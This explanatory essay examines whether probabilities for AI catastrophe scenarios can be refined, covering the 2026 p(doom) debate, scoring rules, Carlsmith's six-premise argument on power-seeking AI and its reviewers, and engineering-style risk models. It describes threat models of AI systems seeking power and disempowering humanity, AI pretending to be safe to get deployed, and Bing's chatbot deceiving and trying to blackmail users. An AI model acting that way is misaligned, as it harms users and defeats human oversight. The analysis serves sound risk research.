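# Can the probabilities of specific AI catastrophe scenarios be refined?

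## What a probability for an AI catastrophe scenario means, and what refining it would mean

An AI catastrophe scenario is a specified chain of events involving artificial intelligence that ends in a specified harm by a specified date. In one common scenario, AI systems escape human control and take over. In another, people use AI to carry out an attack that kills a very large number of people. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters attach probabilities to such scenarios, often called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Estimates range from well under 1% to 99.99%, the figure given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. People disagree about whether closer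 analysis can turn such numbers into anything better than personal opinion.

The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans, writing "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). This estimate was for future systems, and Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which cites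 the BBC.

Some prominent researchers backed the warning. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a long-standing figure in AI safety, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Others objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job title sounds like an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the number "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told CNN in August that all such estimates were wild guesses, yet gave one of 10% to 20%, as Scribner recounts.

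A far lower number was circulating the same week. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited a panel of AI experts whose median estimate for the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3%. That is less than a thirtieth of Hubinger's "above 10%", but the two numbers describe different events. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies by about 2036. The panel was asked about a smaller disaster by an earlier date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the loss of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

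Extinction through AI by 2036 would also count as a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, so anyone who puts the probability of such an extinction above 10% must also put the probability of such a catastrophe above 10%. The panel's median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 2%. Definitions and dates therefore explain much of the apparent gap, but the remaining factor of at least five is a real difference of opinion.

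Other definitions of catastrophe give other probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late 2025 study of 272 experts, defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years. Time frames can also shift when an estimate is repeated. Shendruk's critique quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later, which cuts the period by more than half.

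### Frequency and degree of belief

When an insurer puts a driver's chance of an accident this year at 5%, it means that about five of every hundred similar drivers will have one. Probability in this sense is a frequency, which anyone can check by counting, but it breaks down when there is only one case to count. A coin tossed once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, however fair the coin. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defended a strict frequency theory, accepted the consequence. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all for us" when it refers to a single person (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*). Human extinction can happen at most once, so on the frequency view Hubinger's 10% is meaningless and can't be too high or too low.

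The alternative is to read a probability as a degree of belief, a measure of how confident some person is. This is usually defined through betting. Your degree of belief in an event is *p* if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for *p* dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. Someone who puts extinction at 10% thinks ten cents is a fair price. Nobody could collect on that particular ticket, so the definition has to rest on the price the person thinks fair, whether or not any bet takes place. A third school treats probability as a physical tendency, like the tendency of a loaded die to land on six, and some of its members apply that idea to single events. But even if AI development has such a tendency towards catastrophe, nobody can measure it by repeating the trial, so any number for it is again somebody's belief.

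A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another, or the person is open to a sure loss. Suppose someone gives extinction through AI by 2036 a 10% chance and an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 only 2%. A bookmaker can sell this person a $1 ticket on extinction for ten cents and buy a $1 ticket on catastrophe from them for two. If extinction happens by 2036, it also counts as a catastrophe, so both tickets pay and the payouts cancel out. If it does not, the bookmaker owes nothing and may still collect on the catastrophe ticket. Either way, the bookmaker gains at least eight cents.

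But coherence is a weak requirement, since one person can put the probability of extinction at 0.01% and another at 90%, and both can be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if coherence is the only requirement, there is no counterpart to truth to serve as a standard for telling good probability assignments from bad ones. The debate over refining AI risk estimates is largely a search for such a standard.

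### Conditional probabilities and reference classes

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, but if you learn that the result is even, the probability rises to (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

The expert panel supplies a real example. Forecasting Research Institute asked its respondents to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 turns out slow, and then to suppose that it turns out rapid. The median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% on the slow assumption and 1% on the rapid one. Imagine a single person who holds both figures, treats slow and rapid as the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. That person's overall probability is

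0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08% = 0.31%.

Someone else might accept both conditional figures and think rapid progress 75% likely, which gives 0.77%. These two people agree about how dangerous each world is but disagree about how fast AI will advance, a question on which new evidence arrives every month. Conditional probabilities also determine how a person should update on evidence. Under the standard rule, someone who becomes certain that progress is rapid, and learns nothing else relevant, should move from 0.31% to 1%.

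A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, the share of those cases in which the event occurred. Most cases belong to many classes. A man who wants to know his chance of living to 80 could look at men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and each group has its own rate. The choice of class often matters little. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that estimates of car-accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on the data set, which insurers can tolerate. The classes proposed for AI catastrophe include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. These have little in common, and nothing in the historical record shows which of them AI resembles, if any.

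### Calibration and the Brier score

Even if we can't check a single degree of belief, we may be able to check many together. A forecaster is well calibrated when about 30% of the events they give a probability of 30% happen, and likewise for every other probability.

Judging forecasts by calibration alone can favor an uninformative forecast over a useful one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who is more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. This second forecast is more useful but worse calibrated, because one of the five front-runners won, which is 20% rather than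 10%.

Unlike calibration, the Brier score can distinguish an informed forecast from an empty one. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Summed over the 100 cardinals, the empty forecast scores 0.99 and the informed one about 0.85.

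The score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, evaluated ten actual rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. (Brier counted rain and no rain separately, so these figures are twice what the modern yes-or-no version gives.) Ten forecasts were enough to show a large gap because rain is common.

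Suppose Ann forecasts a 0.1% chance of a global catastrophe by some date, and Ben forecasts 2%, twenty times as high. If no catastrophe happens by then, Ann scores 0.001² = 0.000001 and Ben scores 0.02² = 0.0004, a difference of about 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, the scores for forecasts of 50% and 60% on an event that happens differ by 0.09, more than two hundred times as much.

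The squaring doesn't cause this, because the quiet outcome is weak evidence under any scoring rule. Ann gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and Ben gave it 98%, so a listener who trusted them equally beforehand should afterwards favour Ann by 50.5% to 49.5%. A catastrophe would favour Ben by twenty to one, but everyone hopes never to see that evidence, and after an extinction nobody would be left to use it.

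Fields that test forecasts of rare events need many cases. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines how well scores can separate rival forecasts when the true probability is 0.001, using between 2,000 and 20,000 cases at a time. The Brier score can also favor the less useful forecast when an event is unlikely. *The problem with the Brier score* considers an event with a true probability of 10% and two forecasts, 0% and 25%. Over many trials, the 0% forecast scores better because it is closer to 10%, though anyone who believed it would take no precautions.

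### Four things "refined" could mean

Refining a probability could mean bringing it closer to the truth. For a one-off event, that truth is hard to define, because the event either happens or does not, and in hindsight the perfect forecast was 0% or 100%. People usually want the number that the present evidence supports. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that such a number exists regardless of what anyone believes, though other philosophers doubt it. In practice, the evidence for accuracy has to be indirect. It can come from a forecaster's record on other questions, or from smaller and earlier harms. Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)*, which discusses forecasts of AI disasters of various sizes, that we can observe the smaller losses and that they may tell us something about the larger risks.

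Refining an estimate could also mean making it more stable, so that different methods, people and wordings of the same question lead to roughly the same number. An estimate that changes tenfold with the phrasing is unreliable. But agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because forecasters who read the same essays may make the same errors.

Responsiveness to evidence is a different virtue. A responsive estimate moves in the right direction and by a sensible amount when relevant evidence arrives, as in the step from 0.31% to 1% above. An estimate can be responsive even if its starting level is poor, as long as the forecaster can say beforehand which findings would raise or lower it. Research on AI systems can then be used to update the estimate.

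Finally, an estimate could be good enough for a decision even if its level is wrong. If an analyst overstates every risk tenfold, the ranking of the risks stays the same, and so does the comparison of which of two safeguards removes the larger share of the danger. The error only distorts the decision about how much to spend in total. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses its estimates this way, to rank 24 risks and to compare business as usual with a world that adopts practical safeguards. An accurate estimate, however, may still not help with a decision. Harford retells the story of a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the planners had not asked whether that power would come from mainframes or laptops.

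A method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe scenario has to address accuracy, stability, responsiveness, and usefulness for ranking risks or comparing safeguards, because an estimate can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Analysts take four positions on how to proceed. Some split a takeover scenario into premises, assign each a conditional probability and multiply them. Others want quantitative risk models like those engineers build for hazardous plants, with explicit paths from a first event to a final harm. A third group trusts the pooled judgement of subject experts and of forecasters with tested records. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with all three groups, arguing that no available method yields probabilities reliable enough to inform public policy. They republished this argument during the September dispute as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still)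 too unreliable to inform policy* (2026).

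## The case for splitting a takeover scenario into premises

The practice of dividing an AI takeover into steps, each with its own probability, comes largely from one report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, then worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that takes AI risk seriously. He set out an argument in six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. His premises became the common template. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the statistics of such estimates, reports a search of the archives of two online forums devoted to these questions, which found eleven models with explicit steps and probabilities. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten came from people reviewing it.

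The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or keeping power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Power is useful for almost any objective, so an APS system with a faulty objective would have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

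Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it. The last column multiplies them as it goes.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
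| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases his figure for timelines on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. His main doubt about incentives is that collections of specialised systems might perform most tasks, leaving little demand for agents that plan.

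The 40% for alignment difficulty reflects considerations on both sides. Developers currently use machine learning to search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and they neither control nor understand the objectives that result. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot. A system could also pretend to be safe to get deployed, but Carlsmith thinks this is a fairly specific behaviour that testers will be looking for.

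He expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before any failure that causes a trillion dollars in damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. But many companies and governments will have access to the technology, some of them will be careless, and competition will press the careful ones to keep up. Even a trillion-dollar failure doesn't have to end in human disempowerment. Governments and companies might recall products, pass laws or ban some systems, much as countries built fewer reactors after nuclear accidents.

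Carlsmith treats these numbers as tentative. The product ranges from about 0.1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all six premises. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no reasons, and *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* found no published changes to the individual premises. Raising the timelines premise to 100% would lift the product only to 7.9%, and raising the incentives premise to 100% as well would lift it to 9.9%. So either he had become more pessimistic about at least one of the other four premises, or he was allowing more for takeovers outside the argument. In a May 2023 essay, he described a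 shift in the same direction, writing that he now gave less weight to his gut feeling, which was more sceptical of catastrophe than his explicit reasoning. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but the new ones still surprised him when he used them, and he concluded that his gut feeling had not reflected information he already had.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Two people who put the risk at 5% and 65% can argue for a long time without discovering why they disagree. If both assign probabilities to the same six premises, they can see which ones they disagree on. The premises also give critics specific claims to reject. Nate Soares objected that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but weak enough for people to stop, so high-impact failures may rarely stop short of disempowerment. Ben Levinstein pointed out that people might hand power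 to AI systems voluntarily. Researchers can also look for evidence on one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's, with separate entries for whether AI systems know that they are in training and whether misaligned ones will seek power.

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers agreed to publish their numbers. The table ranks the reviewers by overall estimate. For comparison, it also includes Carlsmith's original figures and the medians of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

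| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
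| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith (2021)* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| *Superforecasters (2023)* | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
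| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | <1% | <0.1% | <0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The reviewers' overall estimates differ by a factor of almost four million. Most of that spread comes from Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, who may have misread the catastrophe premise. Without these two, the estimates still differ by a factor of almost 200.

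The premises show where the disagreement lies. Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet the two gave identical answers on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Aschenbrenner thought APS systems less likely to arrive by 2070, expected people to be able to correct failures, and suspected that the values of any systems that took over would be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than ours. Lifland gave the same answers as Carlsmith on timelines and catastrophe, but was somewhat more pessimistic about each of the four premises in between. None of those four differences exceeded a factor of two, but together they made his total nearly six times Carlsmith's.

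The group as a whole disagreed relatively little about incentives. Timelines account for much of the optimism of Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel. Otherwise, the optimists and pessimists differ mainly over alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment, that is, how hard the technical problem is and how well people would respond to early failures. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah filled in the premises before looking at Carlsmith's answers and got 3%, which he soon revised to about 4%. He attributed the small remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate mainly to his own greater optimism about remedies.

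A single column can easily mislead, though, because people can enter the same belief under different premises. The anonymous engineer gave high-impact failures only 10%, expecting early warnings to prevent them, but gave disempowerment 90% if they happened anyway. Aschenbrenner gave 65% and 20%. The products are 9% and 13%, so the two reviewers nearly agree on how likely a misaligned system is to lead to human disempowerment, although they appear to disagree sharply about each premise.

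The superforecasters' answers are the clearest success for the method. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had 21 superforecasters review the report, debate it as a team and update their forecasts in May 2023. Their overall figure of 1% is a fifth of Carlsmith's, but they were more pessimistic than he was about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. The product of those three premises is 42% for them and 21% for him. They were much more optimistic about high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe, where their answers multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the superforecasters doubted the technology or thought alignment easy.

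Part of this gap comes from disagreement over whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics. A record of accurate forecasts gives no obvious authority on that question. The superforecasters gave the claim only 40%, while Carlsmith gave it 95%. Using his figure would more than double the product of their probabilities.

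### Products and direct estimates

A person can also estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, without the premises. Most of the reviewers' overall estimates match the product of their premise probabilities to within rounding, so they add no information, but four differ.

| | Product of the premises | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2% | 1% |
| Respondents to the *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* survey (averages) | 18.7% | 23.2% |
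| Self-described experts in that survey (averages) | 29.6% | 39.1% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |

The survey figures are not comparable with the other rows, because they assume that someone does invent artificial general intelligence (AGI) and have no 2070 deadline. But in every row the direct estimate is higher. This need not mean that anyone made a mistake. A direct question may bring to mind takeovers that the premises leave out, and in a group, the product of the median answers can differ from the median of the members' own products. Neither explanation shows which number is better, and critics of the method, including Soares and Kokotajlo, suspect that splitting an event into stages makes it look less likely than it is.

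### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty leaves out a good deal of uncertainty. Someone might arrive at 40% by averaging two possibilities, that alignment will be easy and that it will be very hard, without knowing which is true. Two projects replace each single number with a distribution over possible values.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances and independently of the other. There are four equally likely cases:

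- both steps at 90%: the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%
- one step at 90% and the other at 10% (two cases): the risk is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%
- both steps at 10%: the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

The median risk is 9%, but the mean is (81 + 9 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 25%. A product is large only when every factor is high, so most cases have a low risk, and the minority with a very high risk pull up the mean. Adding more steps widens the gap.

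*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* builds on this effect. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. It adapted Carlsmith's premises into a survey, which 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk answered. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a value for each premise from the range of answers and multiplied the values. In more than half of the simulated worlds, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was below 3%. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%. It advises funders to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, above all by studying how hard alignment is, instead of refining the average.

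That advice holds up better than the headline figure of 1.6%, which is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each simulated probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* results together, takes the *n*th root and converts back to a probability. This is a reasonable way to pool several people's opinions, but a poor way to handle uncertainty about which world we are in. If a coin toss decides whether a risk is 1% or 49%, the chance of the bad outcome, and so the fair betting price, is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. For the essay's simulated worlds, the ordinary mean is 9.65%, six times the headline figure. The probability of catastrophe can therefore be close to 10% even if we probably live in a low-risk world.

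The inputs have problems too, many of which the essay admits. Some respondents assumed that no other disaster would strike first, and others did not. They understood "alignment" in different ways, and those torn between a very high and a very low value could not enter both. The analysis changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. More fundamentally, the simulation treats a spread of opinion among 42 people as a spread of possible worlds, though their disagreement may reflect which essays they have read more than how hard alignment might turn out to be.

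*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the second project, an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program that displays a calculation as a diagram. Users move a slider for each premise, choose how much weight to give each reviewer, and can add broader considerations, such as the fate of less intelligent species. The article's main argument for explicit models comes from a dispute over abandoned oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After decades of deadlock, a shared model moved the debate on to specific assumptions, and 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan. But that dispute involved many things people could measure, while the sliders in the AI model record opinions.

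The article gives 9.15% as the median among the reviewers. Multiplying the median answers for each premise in the table above gives a similar figure, between 8% and 10% depending on how one treats the incomplete rows. But the median of the twelve overall estimates is under 3%. Few reviewers are near the median on every premise, and one very low answer is enough to make a reviewer's overall estimate low.

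The Analytica model also fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers. The fitted curve implies that about 5% of experts would put the risk above 27%, but three of the twelve reviewers in the table (25%) put it at 30% or more. This is probably because the model fits each question separately, although people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the others. Carlsmith had noticed the same weakness when he sampled from ranges for his own premises. In the two-step example, the mean risk rises from 25% to 41% if the steps are always both at 90% or both at 10%. Any simulation that draws each premise independently will tend to miss this effect.

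### Counting the ways to survive

Both extensions keep Carlsmith's list of things that must go wrong. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne turn the list around in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen:

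- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research that would make it so
- powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have dangerous goals

Destruction requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is the product of four conditional probabilities of failure. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of succeeding, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, arrives at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. Someone who gives each a 20% chance arrives at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

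The calculation still multiplies a chain of probabilities, but people now have to name what would save us and justify the probability they give it, whereas Carlsmith's premises encourage them to look for reasons why a disaster might stall. Carlsmith had restated his own premises as ways to avoid catastrophe, but he subtracted his original probabilities from 100%, which guaranteed a matching answer, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

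The stories may not be alternatives. Soares argued in his review that survival requires several things to go right together, and Lifland also thought that Carlsmith should have asked what it takes to reach safety. If humanity needed four safeguards and each had a 50% chance of working given the others, the probability of survival would be 6.25% and the probability of disaster almost 94%. The same four inputs would lead to the opposite conclusion if one safeguard were enough. Even oversight, which counts as a single story, has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. A safeguard with a 1% chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

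### Which premises have met new evidence

Events since 2021 are most relevant to the premises about timelines and incentives. Carlsmith's reason for doubting the incentives was that people might not need AI systems that plan. His 2023 essay noted that people were already using Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue goals on the internet. By late 2026, companies were selling agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. AI progress over the same years makes his 65% for timelines look low.

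Competition matters for high-impact failures because it pushes careful developers to deploy sooner. Carlsmith's essay cites Google declaring an emergency over AI in response to its rivals, and Microsoft's chief executive announcing that "the race starts today". Evidence on alignment difficulty is harder to interpret. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot deceived and tried to blackmail users. Carlsmith thought this was bad news, but not the kind of deception that worries him most. Such failures suggest that alignment is hard, but they are also the warnings he hoped would lead people to fix the problem. There is no direct evidence on disempowerment yet, since no AI system has caused anything close to a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is a question of value, which events may never settle.

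Few revisions have been published. Carlsmith's report still gives the May 2022 figure of more than 10%, and he said that the superforecasters' lower numbers had moved him only somewhat. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than is typical at Anthropic. Soares had called the original 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith has since moved in his direction, though nowhere near 77%.

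New evidence on timelines and incentives can't settle the disagreement with the superforecasters. If both sides treated these two premises as certain and left their other answers unchanged, Carlsmith's original 5.1% would rise to 9.9%, and the superforecasters' 0.2% would rise to 0.3%. The ratio would grow from about 25 to about 34, because the superforecasters were already more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive and that people would want to build them. The other answers might also change, however. Carlsmith had counted five decades of research as a reason to hope that alignment would be manageable, and researchers will have less time if APS systems arrive early.

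## The case for quantitative risk models borrowed from engineering

Carlsmith's premises are broad. His 65% for high-impact failures covers every way a misaligned AI system might cause a trillion dollars of damage, and no records exist that could support or correct it. Engineers who assess reactors, aircraft and chemical plants have a similar problem, because the worst accidents happen too rarely to estimate their probability from past cases. They instead break an accident down into smaller events that do have records, such as a pump failing or a valve sticking, and calculate the accident's probability from the probabilities of those events. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Several research groups now want to assess AI in the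 same way.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes. Suppose a plant overheats if its cooling pump breaks down or loses power, and the pump loses power only if the grid fails and the backup generator does not start. As invented figures, say the grid has a 10% chance of failing this year, the generator a 5% chance of not starting when needed, and the pump a 1% chance of breaking down. When a failure requires all of its causes, engineers multiply their probabilities, so the chance of losing power is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. When any one cause is enough, they add the probabilities and subtract the overlap, so the chance of overheating is 0.5% + 1% − (0.5% × 1%), or about 1.5%.

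An event tree runs forward from a first event to its possible outcomes. If the grid fails (10%), the generator either starts (95%) or does not (5%). If it does not start and the plant also has batteries, they either last until the grid returns (80%) or run out (20%). The worst branch has a probability of 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1%, and the other branches end in a near miss or no incident.

Both diagrams can mislead when one cause produces several failures. A flood might cut off grid power and disable the generator, in which case a 5% chance of generator failure is far too low for the days when the plant needs the generator. The same problem arises with AI, because a single capable system might help someone with every step of an attack.

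### SaferAI's method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step procedure for building such models for AI. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. Their method rests on one equation:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability that the whole sequence succeeds × harm per success.

For deliberate misuse, the models estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones.

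The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones and keep those that are common in the historical record or that AI seems likely to change.

They then divide each scenario into parameters, which are easier to think about and to match with a test of what AI can do. But a list of specific steps will leave out some routes an attacker could take, which an expert judging the whole scenario might have allowed for. So they split only until an expert can estimate each parameter, and stop earlier if data exist for the larger event but not for its parts.

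The third step is to estimate a baseline, the level of risk if attackers had no useful AI. The estimate comes from past rates, incident reports and expert review. To check the review, the team planted three false figures among the twelve that one reviewer examined, and the reviewer objected to all three.

Next, the modellers need evidence about AI. Direct measurements of its effect on real attacks are scarce, so they choose indicators, usually benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems). A benchmark is cheap to run on every new system. If existing systems can't yet do its hardest tasks, the modellers can also use it to ask about systems that nobody has built.

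The fifth step connects the indicators to the parameters. The modellers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts to estimate the parameter, assuming that this is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve and that attackers have full use of that system. The estimates form a curve that maps benchmark performance to a parameter, such as the probability that an attacker gets into a network. The difference from the baseline is the uplift, the increase in risk due to AI. The experts also state how uncertain they are, following a structured elicitation protocol.

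Finally, the modellers combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, as *'Dissolving' AI Risk* did. The computer treats each estimate as a range of possible values, some more likely than others. It repeatedly draws a random value from each range and puts the values into the equation. If expected annual harm exceeds $1 billion in 900 of 1,000 runs, the model implies a 90% probability that it exceeds that amount.

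The draws are estimates of an expected toll, so they represent doubt about the long-run average and leave out the luck of a particular year. For common crimes, the toll in any one year is close to that average. But an attack with a 1% chance each year of killing a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, although in most years it would kill nobody. Someone worried about catastrophe would usually rather know the 1% chance than the expected toll.

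### A worked example

The figures below are invented and describe no real type of attack.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Probability of getting in | 50% | 60% |
| Probability of then avoiding detection | 40% | 50% |
| Probability of then doing damage | 25% | 40% |
| Probability that the whole sequence succeeds | 5% | 12% |
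| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 54 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected annual harm | $20 million | $135 million |

AI raises no single input by more than 60%, but together the increases multiply the number of attempts by 2.25, the probability of success by 2.4 and the harm per success by 1.25. Expected harm is therefore 6.75 times as large.

Analysts can also use the model to compare safeguards. A defence that lowered the probability of the last step from 40% back to 25% would cut the expected harm by three-eighths, to about $84 million. An error in the number of groups would not change that proportion.

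The model can also include uncertainty about the three steps. In this example, each step has an 80% chance of being as difficult as the table shows, a 10% chance of being much harder for the attacker and a 10% chance of being much easier. The attacker's chances of success at the three steps are 30%, 25% and 20% if they are harder, and 90%, 80% and 70% if they are easier. If all three are easier, about half of all attempts succeed and the expected harm is $567 million.

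How often that happens depends on whether the steps vary independently, and they might well vary together. If an AI system is better in practice than expected from its benchmark score, it will probably be better at helping with all three steps.

| Expected annual harm | Steps vary independently | Steps vary together |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $135 million | $135 million |
| Mean | $140 million | $166 million |
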